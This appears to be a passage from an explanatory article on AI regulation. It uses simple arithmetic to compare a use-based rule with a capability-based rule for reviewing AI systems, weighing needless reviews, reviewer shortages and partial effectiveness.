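net benefit of the capability rule = 4h − 4k

The capability rule is better if h > 5 − 20c + k. If needless reviews caused no loss, h would have to exceed 5. If each one causes a loss of 0.05 units under either rule, the threshold falls to about 4, because the use rule reviews 20 times as many harmless systems. But a needless capability review might take a popular model away from its users for weeks, as the June order may have done. If that is a loss of 3 units and c is still 0.05, h must exceed 7.

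Because the groups don't overlap, lawmakers can consider each rule separately. The use rule is worth having if c is below 0.25, and the capability rule is worth adding if h is greater than k. If each needless review counts as a loss of 0.05, the country should adopt both rules even if h is only 2. It needs to choose between them only if it lacks the resources for both.

A shortage of reviewers can change which systems a regulator should review first. The use rule prevents 0.2 units of harm per review, while the capability rule prevents 0.5h units. If the reviews take equally long, the regulator should start with the capable systems whenever h is above 0.4. If a capability review takes 10 times as long, that threshold rises to 4.

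Real reviews also fail to prevent some of the harm. If the use rule prevents 80% of the harm from the systems it catches and the capability rule only 50%, the totals are 16 and 2h, so h must exceed 8 for the capability rule to prevent more. A capability rule that applies only from release would prevent even less of the harm from accidents during testing. Starting its duties earlier would make the rule more effective without adding models to the list.
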